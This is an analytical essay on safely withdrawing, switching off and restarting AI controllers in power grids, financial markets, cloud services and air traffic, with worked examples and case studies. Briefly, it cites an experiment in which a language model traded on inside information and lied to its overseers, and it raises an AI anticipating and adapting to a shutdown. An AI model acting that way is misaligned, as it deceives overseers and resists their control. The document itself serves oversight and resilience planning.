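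Two calls from the same neighbour about the same line are not independent evidence, but FirstEnergy also heard from field staff, other control rooms and a nuclear station whose operator said at 3:42 p.m., "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." The alarms had also failed before, so the initial chance of a failure was probably higher than one in 1,000. An operator who receives a conflicting report should check it against the directly wired displays.

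### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know how a cascade ended, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned the outcome of an obscure historical conflict thought it had been more likely than did people who hadn't learned it. They also had trouble setting that knowledge aside.

Investigators worked out the 1,500 MW figure after the event with detailed simulations, while an operator in the control room would have had to guess how much load to shed and where. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The official report supports this in one passage, but another says that by 3:46 p.m. "it may already have been too late". The 2.4-percentage-point calculation is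 sound as a threshold, but it doesn't show that shedding load would have worked.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that removing any one of the causes it identified could have broken the chain. This finding is useful for preventing a repeat, but it can make every omission, such as the untrimmed trees or the failed alarms, look decisive. Reviewers can judge an operator's choice more fairly if they give the same displays and telephone calls to crews who don't know the outcome and count how many shed load.

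Case studies also leave out most of the decisions that matter, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a blackout and very little about an afternoon when an operator shed load and the grid survived. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous afternoons. They shed load on 200, two of which end in blackouts, and wait on the other 800, eight of which end in blackouts. The blackout rate is 1% either way, but someone who read only the ten blackout reports would find that operators had waited in eight of them and might conclude that waiting was the mistake.

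Even with the full record, comparing blackout rates on afternoons with and without load shedding could be misleading. If operators shed load only on the worst afternoons, equal rates would mean that shedding had prevented many blackouts, whereas the same result would mean it had achieved nothing if they shed load at random. A fair comparison needs a record of how dangerous each afternoon looked before anyone acted.

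A record of a near miss is useful only if it reaches the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio similar in design to Three Mile Island. Operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon, but the reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core. That warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they cut back the cooling too soon 18 months later.

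Companies that use AI controllers could keep better records than this at fairly low cost. Each time the chance of a cascade passes a set level, the system could save the state of the grid, the AI's estimate of p0, the operator's choice and the result. Engineers could then replay the event in a simulator with and without the action. Any errors in the simulator would carry over to the replay, which is a serious weakness if the simulator leaves out voltage or the way protection systems behave.

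Interventions also make the AI's estimates harder to check. If a controller gives a 5% chance of collapse on 200 occasions and nobody intervenes, about ten collapses should follow. If operators intervene every time and no collapse follows, either the operators prevented the collapses or the estimates were too high. Engineers can partly solve this by testing the controller's predictions of more frequent events that happen before an operator has time to act, such as a line exceeding its rating in the next five minutes.

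## Withdrawing AI control without causing a second failure

An operator may be right to withdraw their own AI controller and still help cause a second failure, because other operators facing the same trouble may withdraw at the same time. This can happen whether they remove the AI from control or take their own assets out of the shared system.

| | One operator acts | Everyone acts at once |
|---|---|---|
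| Removing the AI from control | A city switches to a cruder fallback, which needs 60 MW from a regional reserve of 200 MW | Ten cities need 600 MW, and the reserve covers only three of them |
| Leaving the shared system | A 60 MW data centre moves to its own generators to protect its servers, and the grid's frequency barely changes | Twenty-five data centres take 1,500 MW off the grid, and voltage and frequency jump |

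An operator can switch off its AI without pulling out of the grid or market, and it can pull out while leaving the AI on. A power station can switch off its AI and keep generating, and a bank can switch off a trading AI and keep its shares. When some trading firms switched off their programs in the 2010 flash crash, they also stopped buying, because they bought through those programs.

### Data centres leaving the Virginia grid

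At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, but PJM, the regional grid operator, places it in the zone of Dominion, the Virginia utility. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays correctly cleared each short circuit within 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage still dipped sharply each time.

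About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment. Many of the data centres used a fixed rule, not an AI, to count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switched the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off it for hours.

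For each data centre this was a sensible precaution, because repeated dips may come before a longer power cut. Together, the departures pushed the voltage up to 7% above nominal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring it down. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 Hz, because the Eastern Interconnection is many times larger than the 30 GW system used earlier.

The reconnection equipment and the counting rule both worked as designed, but their timing led to the load loss. If the equipment had delayed its remaining attempts by 45 seconds, no minute would have contained three dips, and most of the load would probably have stayed connected. NERC advises grid companies to consider this kind of load loss when they set up automatic reconnection.

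A larger event on 22 July 2026 shows how one group's withdrawal can cause another to withdraw. After a mechanical failure on a single line, 2,970 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid in the Dominion zone. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW dropped off in response. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Its operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30.

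Regulators are still writing the rules for data centres. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked grid companies to study which faults could make many data centres disconnect at once, and to set up direct communication with them. Companies had to report what they had done, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing. Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards and registration rules for these loads by 31 December, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

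The most useful requirement would specify how severe a dip or rise a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, but PJM doesn't expect NERC's standards to include it until 2027. Until then, the owners set that limit themselves, and they have good reason to prioritise protecting their own servers.

### Why AI investors might run together

Financial firms face a similar choice when a shock hits. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who can run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. An investor who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays c and receives b if the financial system survives. A crisis happens if the share who run exceeds the system's strength, θ, which each investor can estimate only roughly.

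Consider an investor who is exactly undecided. In the model, this investor has no idea how many others will run and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying is worth θ × b − c on average. The investor is undecided when this equals zero, which gives the strength below which a crisis occurs:

θ* = c / b.

If staying costs 3 and returns 10, the threshold is 30%. A system that could survive losing 25% of its investors still fails, because too many leave for fear that others will.

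AI enters the model in three ways, the first of which is better information. This leaves the threshold where it was but makes investors act more alike. Suppose the errors in their estimates are spread evenly up to some maximum:

| Strength of the system | Share who run if estimates are off by up to 20 points | Share who run if estimates are off by up to 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17.5% | None |
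| 25% | 42.5% | All |

Better estimates stop the pointless selling in the stronger system. In the weaker system, a crisis happens either way, but better estimates leave no buyers.

AI systems may also share information. If investors rely heavily on the same public signal, a financial system of a given strength may survive or fail depending only on what they expect of one another. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics warns that many institutions buy from the same few vendors, and that even different vendors may retrain their models at about the same time. Their AIs could then reach the same conclusion almost simultaneously. But sharing a model doesn't guarantee this. In the European Central Bank experiment described earlier, identical language models with the same instructions sometimes disagreed about whether to redeem.

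Speed is the only one of the three that moves the threshold. Suppose humans who try to run succeed with probability p, because some are too slow, while AI investors always succeed. If AI makes up a share μ of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

With c / b at 30% and p at 60%, the threshold is 18% when all investors are human and 24% when half are AI. A system with a strength of 20% would be safe in the first case but fail in the second. It would become vulnerable once AI made up more than a sixth of investors.

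Anything that helps investors leave faster, such as a better telephone line, would also raise the threshold, so none of this depends on the AI being intelligent. The model is also limited because investors choose only once, nothing interrupts them, and Danielsson and Uthemann did not fit it to data from a real crisis. It is a good explanation of how faster exits could make a market more fragile, but it can't show how likely an AI-driven run is.

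The same abilities can calm a market. When AI investors classify a shock as minor, they stay in the market or buy, and the shock fades quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse. A regulator watching daily price movements would see them shrink and could easily overlook the danger.

### Lending that starts without a meeting

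Central banks normally decide case by case whether to lend to institutions in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect runs that once took days or weeks to happen in minutes or hours, which would leave no time for a committee to decide. They propose facilities that lend automatically when market indicators reach a preset level.

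The promise of such a loan may matter more than the loan itself. If AI investors know that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by 10%, strategies that pay off only after a 20% fall become less attractive. In a rough extension of the model, a facility that covered half the cost of staying through a crisis would lower the threshold in the first example from 30% to about 18%, so the system with a strength of 25% would survive.

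Firms may take bigger risks if they know exactly when the central bank will help, and some might even push prices down to the level that triggers that help. Central banks have traditionally stayed vague about their plans partly for this reason. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring collateral and lending less than the collateral is worth, which protects the central bank's money but doesn't fully remove the incentive to take bigger risks.

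Danielsson and Uthemann also propose connecting the authorities' AI directly to private firms' AI systems. The official system would query each private system for its response to a shock or a rescue, combine the responses, send back the result and repeat the process. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with financial firms in 2024, but Danielsson and Uthemann think linked AIs could do it much faster and over more rounds. If 40 of 50 banks' systems would sell the same bonds after a 5% fall, the authorities would learn this before the fall happened.

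That works only if the systems' answers match what they would actually do. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model traded illegally on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. The links could also make the problem worse, because sending every firm the same summary of the others' plans would give them a shared signal, which is one cause of runs in the model. It would be safer for the authorities to keep the combined results to themselves, but this would rule out the repeated rounds that make the exercise informative.

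### Whether anyone can switch off AI in a crisis

Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that authorities can't simply turn AI off as they would suspend trading. By the time they want to, financial firms may depend on it to function, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Many AIs in different institutions also interact, so stopping some changes the conditions for the rest. An AI may even anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it. These points come from a slide presentation and aren't supported by measurements, but the point about dependence closely matches the grid example in which disconnecting the AI also stops the batteries.

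A faulty system left running can do more harm than a shutdown, as Knight Capital's trading program did. The choice therefore depends largely on how long the fault will last. Suppose a faulty AI does $2 million of damage a minute. Withdrawing it would cost $30 million in lost service and carry a 10% chance of a second failure costing $200 million, for an expected total of $50 million. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if repairing the AI while it runs would take more than 25 minutes.

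Suppose every firm using the AI withdraws it at once, raising the chance of a second failure to 60%. The expected cost rises to $150 million, and withdrawal is worthwhile only if the repair would take more than 75 minutes. Danielsson's warning therefore applies much more strongly to a simultaneous shutdown than to a single firm's.

The harm from switching off a trading AI also depends on what happens to its orders and positions. A bank that switches off its AI but keeps the positions stays in the market. If the switch also sells everything the AI owned, a regulator who orders 50 banks to use it makes them all sell at once, as in a run. The default should normally be to cancel unexecuted orders and hold existing positions, with staff ready to reduce any that become dangerous.

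Danielsson's point about dependence could also support keeping a working fallback. He would probably answer that competition makes this unlikely, since he doubts firms' promises to keep humans involved once AI saves them money. A fallback that sits idle for years is an easy cost to cut. Regulators who want one will probably have to require and test it.

### How Amazon recovered by switching automation off

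Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, ended a major outage partly by disabling automatic functions, which were conventional software rather than AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage in its Northern Virginia region from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day.

The trouble started with a hidden defect in the automation that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database service (InfoQ, 2025). The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) translates a service's name into the addresses of its computers. Two copies of a program interfered with each other and left DynamoDB's DNS entry empty, so other systems could not find the database. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers restored it by hand. Amazon then disabled the automation worldwide until it could fix the defect.

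The outage continued after the database was restored. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out before they finished. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, which let it catch up. Some customers had to wait for new servers, much as load shedding leaves some customers without power.

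Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, then began to remove healthy capacity. Their checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so the same servers failed one check and passed the next. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy capacity back into use, and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m. (FAUN.dev, 2025).

Suppose ten servers each run at 70% of capacity. If mistaken checks remove four of them, the other six have to run at 117%, and some may fail. But if those four really had broken, keeping them in use would lose 40% of customers' requests. Engineers therefore need evidence that the checks are wrong before switching the checks off. At Amazon, the check results kept changing, which strongly suggested that the checks were wrong.

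The outage shows that engineers can switch automation off in a crisis, but the conditions were favourable. They disabled specific functions and left the rest of the system running. They knew how to do the work by hand, and the servers already in use did not need the disabled functions from second to second. A learned controller that balances a grid would be much harder to remove.

Amazon also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove after failed checks. A similar limit would help wherever automatic rules can withdraw equipment. In Virginia, the limit would have to cover many owners, for instance by letting no more than 300 MW of data centres in one area use the same counting rule.

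### Losing a supplier overnight

A company can also lose its AI because someone else withdraws it. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 that led it to disable two models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

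Access returned in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

The government had acted on a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, since other public models could find the same software flaws. Before the model returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. A company that relied on the model would therefore have got back a slightly different system and needed to retest it before trusting it with the same work.

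Fable 5 had been public for only three days when its supplier withdrew it, so few companies could have come to depend on it. The episode shows how quickly a supplier may have to withdraw a model, but it provides little evidence about how much damage a withdrawal would do after years of use.

An older model from the same supplier would have worked as a fallback in June 2026, but it would not help if an order covered the whole company or its data centres failed. A second supplier protects against both if it has enough spare capacity. Suppose two suppliers each handle 1,000 requests a second and can each take on 200 more. If one closes and all its customers move to the other, the other receives five times as many extra requests as it can handle. This is the same kind of overload as in the example of the four power lines. Customers who run critical infrastructure should reserve capacity with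 a second supplier or use a fallback that needs no outside model.

### Withdrawing 1,500 MW in five steps

Suppose one AI controls power stations and batteries that together supply 1,500 MW. The grid can absorb the loss of 300 MW every five minutes, because its reserves can cover that much and operators need five minutes to replace them. The operator should then move the equipment to its fallback in groups:

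number of steps = total / amount per step, rounded up = 1,500 / 300 = 5

time from first step to last = (number of steps − 1) × interval = 4 × 5 = 20 minutes.

| Minute | Moved to the fallback so far | Still under the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 5 | 600 MW | 900 MW |
| 10 | 900 MW | 600 MW |
| 15 | 1,200 MW | 300 MW |
| 20 | 1,500 MW | 0 MW |

Withdrawing AI control in steps delays the operator by 20 minutes, which is unnecessary if all the fallbacks work. But if they don't, a simultaneous switch could leave the grid 1,500 MW short, five times what its reserves can cover. With steps, the first faulty fallback leaves the grid at most 300 MW short, and the operator can pause before switching the next group. Each step should wait until frequency, voltage and line loads are back within limits and the reserves are available again, even if its scheduled time has passed.

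A withdrawal spaced over 20 minutes is sometimes too slow. If the AI's errors will trip a line in just over ten minutes, there is time for only three steps, at minutes 0, 5 and 10, and each has to move 500 MW. The operator would need another 200 MW of reserve for each step, or would have to shed load first. Freezing the AI's commands at the sites still awaiting withdrawal may give the operator more time, as long as their present settings are safe. If that fails, immediate withdrawal can be the right choice, but the operator should know that the reserves may not be enough.

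If the AI is doing harm at one site, operators should withdraw it from that site first. Otherwise, they should start with a group whose fallback has worked in recent tests, since a success there gives some evidence that the procedure works. They should generally leave equipment that the other fallbacks rely on until last. For example, if the batteries even out small mismatches between supply and demand while power stations change controllers, switching the batteries to their fallback first would make every later step riskier.

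**Coordination.** Companies that share a grid also share its reserves. Suppose the 1,500 MW belongs to ten companies with 150 MW each, all using the same AI. Two of them can safely withdraw in each five-minute slot. If each company picked one of the five slots at random, there would be about a 1% chance that no slot got more than two. A coordinator should therefore assign the slots in advance. Each company would need only a clock and the start time, so the plan would still work if the telephone network failed halfway through.

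The coordinator also needs to know which companies have the fault. If it affects only one version of the AI and four companies use that version, only 600 MW has to move off AI control, which takes two steps. The other six companies should stay under AI control, because withdrawing them would use up reserves that the first four may need, and controllers that still work can help steady the grid.

A fallback should work without the AI, the AI's supplier or the network that connects them. At a power station, it might hold the last safe output and adjust it by a fixed amount as frequency changes, using an on-site sensor. A data centre's backup generators are independent in this way, but independence isn't enough, because data centres disturbed the Virginia grid when they all switched to backup power.

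Companies should therefore test their fallbacks together as well as separately. Each of the ten cities at the start of this section could pass its own test by drawing 60 MW from the regional reserve, and it would take a joint exercise to reveal that the reserve can support only three of them. Companies can run most of that exercise in a simulator. One version should have the supplier disappear without warning, because the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had would be enough to carry out the five steps above, but not to build a missing fallback.

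## Restarting after a stop

Restarting is a separate decision from stopping and has different dangers. Customers, traders or passengers who had to wait may all return at once. Conditions change while the controller is off, so its information about the system goes out of date. The original fault may also still be there, hidden by the stop. In the four-line example, suppose operators cut 100 MW of load after the first trip and the grid then remains stable for an hour. If they reconnect those customers before anyone has repaired the failed line, the other three will again carry 333 MW each.

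### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

A fault in the US air traffic control network led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. According to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the fault made communications and radar feeds unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which control high-altitude traffic. No official account links the fault to AI. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the company behind SMART, the FAA's new AI-enhanced traffic tool, denied any connection.

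Press reports give different start times because some confuse the fault with the order to stop flights. The FAA says the fault began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, while The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) gives the time of the order as about 3:54. Flights resumed at 8:15, so the stop lasted about four hours and 20 minutes.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, and cautioned that the stop did not cause all of them. Some press totals, such as WKNO's 5,000 as of 8 p.m., are lower because reporters took them while airlines were still cancelling flights.

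About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers brought them down using the radios and radar that still worked. Afar's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop* cites a count of 827 diverted flights, 670 of which returned to the airport they had left. Many aircraft and crews were therefore in the wrong place when departures resumed. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 further flights on Saturday, according to Al Jazeera figures cited by The Vanguard USA (2026).

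On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November and forced the change through without realising that the fibre-optic line had a fault, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then flooded the network.

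L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. As a precaution, technicians turned off the suspect broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had found the problem faster, according to WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*.

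Flights resumed before anyone knew the root cause. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) shows that two days later Duffy still could not say whether the installation or the router was to blame. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router, while the manufacturer said its device had worked as the installer configured it. CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed* reports that Duffy told senators in December that technicians had misconfigured the device.

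If the FAA had waited for an agreed explanation of the failure, flights would have stayed on the ground for weeks. The network had settled once L3Harris blocked the two sites, which was enough evidence to resume flights with both sites cut off, but not to reconnect them.

### Reopening a market with an auction

After a trading halt, a stock exchange has to match the orders that built up during the pause. If it resumed ordinary trading, the first sellers would use up the best buy orders, and later sellers might find few buyers. A reopening auction avoids this by executing as many orders as it can at a single price.

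Suppose a stock has fallen from $40 to $38 and trading has paused. Investors want to sell 10,000 shares at any price. Buyers will take 4,000 at $38, another 3,000 at $37 and another 3,000 at $36.50. The auction sells all 10,000 shares at $36.50, the highest price at which there are enough buyers.

On 24 August 2015 many auctions failed to produce a credible price. Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8%, and American shares opened sharply lower. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so trading firms couldn't tell what the funds that held those stocks were worth. Some firms offered very low prices for the funds or stopped buying. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 26%, although the index never fell by much more than 5%. Price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, and most of the pauses were in funds.

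The auctions often prolonged the trouble. Some could set a price only within a narrow range around the last trade, even if that trade was far too low. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $72 with a 5% band. Buyers push it up to $75.60, where trading pauses again. If each auction reopens the fund at the price where it paused, trading pauses four more times before the price returns to $95. The five pauses take 25 minutes in total.

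US exchanges and regulators changed the rules in 2016 and 2017:

| Situation | Rule in August 2015 | Rule since |
|---|---|---|
| The stock's main exchange can't reopen it | Other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes | All exchanges wait for the main one |
| The auction can't fill every order to sell or buy at any price | The auction could go ahead and leave some unfilled | The pause lasts another five minutes and the permitted price range widens |
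| A stock opens in the morning without a trade | The first price band could depend on unreliable quotes | The band starts from the previous day's close |

In the first example, the auction price could now go as low as $36.10, 5% below $38. If sellers needed a price of $35 to find enough buyers, the exchange would wait five minutes and lower the limit to $34.20. The wait gives buyers time to arrive, but it also delays investors who urgently need cash.

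An exchange can also restart with incorrect information about its own state. On 24 January 2023, NYSE staff failed to shut down a backup system properly before the market opened. The main system treated the morning as a continuation of earlier trading and skipped the opening auctions for many stocks. Prices jumped, and the exchange later cancelled trades in more than 250 stocks.

### Reconnecting a blacked-out grid

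Most power stations need outside electricity for their pumps and fans, so they can't restart a dead grid. Operators begin with black-start stations, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own emergency supply, and use them to start larger stations. They reconnect customers in blocks along the way, because generators need some load to run steadily but too much at once slows them down. A common limit for each block is 5% of the generating capacity already running.

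When power returns, a block can draw far more than it did before the blackout, a surge engineers call cold load pickup. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt air conditioner that normally runs a third of the time. Together the air conditioners draw 10 MW on average, and the homes use another 10 MW for everything else. After two hot hours without power, every air conditioner starts at once and the block draws 40 MW instead of 20.

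If the grid has 400 MW of generation running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a 20 MW block of homes is exactly 5% of generation. When power returns, the homes' air conditioners all run at once, which doubles the load to 40 MW, or 10%. Frequency then falls at 0.625 Hz per second, as fast as when the 30 GW system lost 3 GW. Unless generators respond quickly, relays will soon cut customers off again. Operators could reconnect half the homes first, then wait until their air conditioners no longer all run at the same time before reconnecting the rest.

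Rooftop solar adds to the surge because panels typically wait several minutes before reconnecting. The 1.5 GW block of customers in the earlier example drew only 0.9 GW from the grid while its panels were running, but after reconnection it needs the full 1.5 GW until the panels restart. An AI trained only on ordinary demand could underestimate both effects.

Operators also have to join the separate islands they have restored. They first match the islands' frequency, voltage and the timing of their alternating current, because connecting them out of step can damage generators. Restoring Spain's transmission grid after the Iberian blackout of April 2025 took more than 15 hours, until about 4 a.m. the next day.

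### Conditions for returning control to an AI

An AI that returns to service after a repair may behave differently from the one that operators withdrew. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out two safety constraints that apply well here. Safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

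The paper analyses coding agents inside AI companies, using public documents and no operational data. It is useful as a checklist, but it can't show how often safeguards fall behind on a power grid.

For the four lines, the conditions for returning control might be:

| Condition | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Cause identified | Engineers can reproduce the fault in a simulator, and the repaired AI no longer shows it |
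| State resynchronised | The AI's figures for line flows, breaker positions and battery charge match independent readings |
| Past actions audited | Engineers have traced every order since the fault began and dealt with any still pending |
| Parallel running | The AI proposes actions without authority, and none of its proposals would have caused an overload |
| Authority restored in steps | The AI controls batteries first, then power stations, and load shedding last |

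The FAA could reasonably restart without knowing the root cause, because otherwise no flights could depart. A grid company with a working fallback can usually wait until engineers find the cause. If they can't reproduce the fault, they should restore only the functions that the fault could not have affected.

Before the AI resumes control, engineers should reload its records from independent measurements and include any restrictions that operators have imposed, such as a ban on cutting power to the hospital's district. Suppose the AI's last record shows 50 MWh in the city's batteries, but operators have since used 30 MWh. Without the reload, the AI would calculate that the batteries could supply 100 MW for 30 minutes, when they could do so for only 12.

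**Audit.** The AI's orders may contain mistakes that caused no harm at the time, such as a changed setting that matters only in winter. Carlucci and colleagues warn that reviewers who see an AI's explanation before or alongside its work may confirm its stated intent without judging the work independently. Auditors should therefore assess each order against the grid's recorded state before reading the AI's reasons.

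If the AI makes 300 proposals during parallel running and none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous proposals could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At one proposal every five minutes, this test takes 25 hours, and most of the proposals would concern a calm grid, so engineers should also replay the event that led to the withdrawal, along with other emergencies. Even a long quiet period can be misleading. The equipment in Amarillo had been in place for about three weeks before the ground stop.

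In the earlier example, operators withdrew 1,500 MW from AI control in blocks of 300 MW, the most their reserves could cover. They can return it in the same blocks, but five minutes between steps would be too short to tell whether the AI is working properly. Returning one block a day would let operators watch each block through a morning and evening peak. Companies that share a grid should also stagger their returns, because if ten AIs resume together with empty batteries, they may all start charging at once.

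Delaying the restart also has drawbacks, because the fallback may waste energy or carry less power. Suppose each day on the fallback costs $50,000 and a repeat failure would cost $5 million. Another day of testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a repeat by more than one percentage point. Early tests may easily do that, but a tenth day of testing after nine without problems probably won't.

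### Who signs off, and when the AI goes back

One person should be able to stop the AI, but returning control to it should require agreement from three people, any of whom could refuse. An engineer from outside the repair team could confirm the cause and the audit. The shift operator would check the system's state and accept the handover, and the regional coordinator would approve the timing.

Restarting should also require different evidence from stopping. Before the ground stop, Duffy told the FAA's team, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do," according to Bedford's testimony in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). Doubt is enough reason to stop flights when thousands of aircraft depend on a failing network. A restart needs positive evidence that the system is working, although waiting for complete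 certainty would mean never restarting.

The rule should also name someone who can reduce the AI's authority after its return. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks, taken together, name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can contract it. They also describe how a slow decision procedure can make a correct stop order arrive too late. Some triggers should therefore take effect automatically:

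| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The original fault recurs | The fallback takes over at once |
| The AI's line readings differ from the wired ones by more than 5% for a minute | The fallback takes over, using the wired readings |
| The runtime monitor refuses three orders in an hour | The AI loses the function involved |
| The vendor installs a new version | The AI returns to parallel running before the new version gets any authority |
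| The grid enters a condition the tests did not cover | The AI keeps only the functions its safeguards still cover |
| The fallback stops working | Operators reduce the flow on the lines to a level they can manage by hand |

The figures are illustrative, and a company should test them against past operating records. If the limits are too tight, harmless measurement errors will keep triggering the removal of a working AI.

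The AI should not regain control automatically when a reading returns to normal. During Amazon's outage, load balancers repeatedly removed and restored the same servers because the servers' test results kept changing. On a grid, each switch between the AI and the fallback could disturb the flow on the lines. After control has gone back to the fallback, the AI should have to meet the return conditions again, starting with an explanation of why it failed this time.
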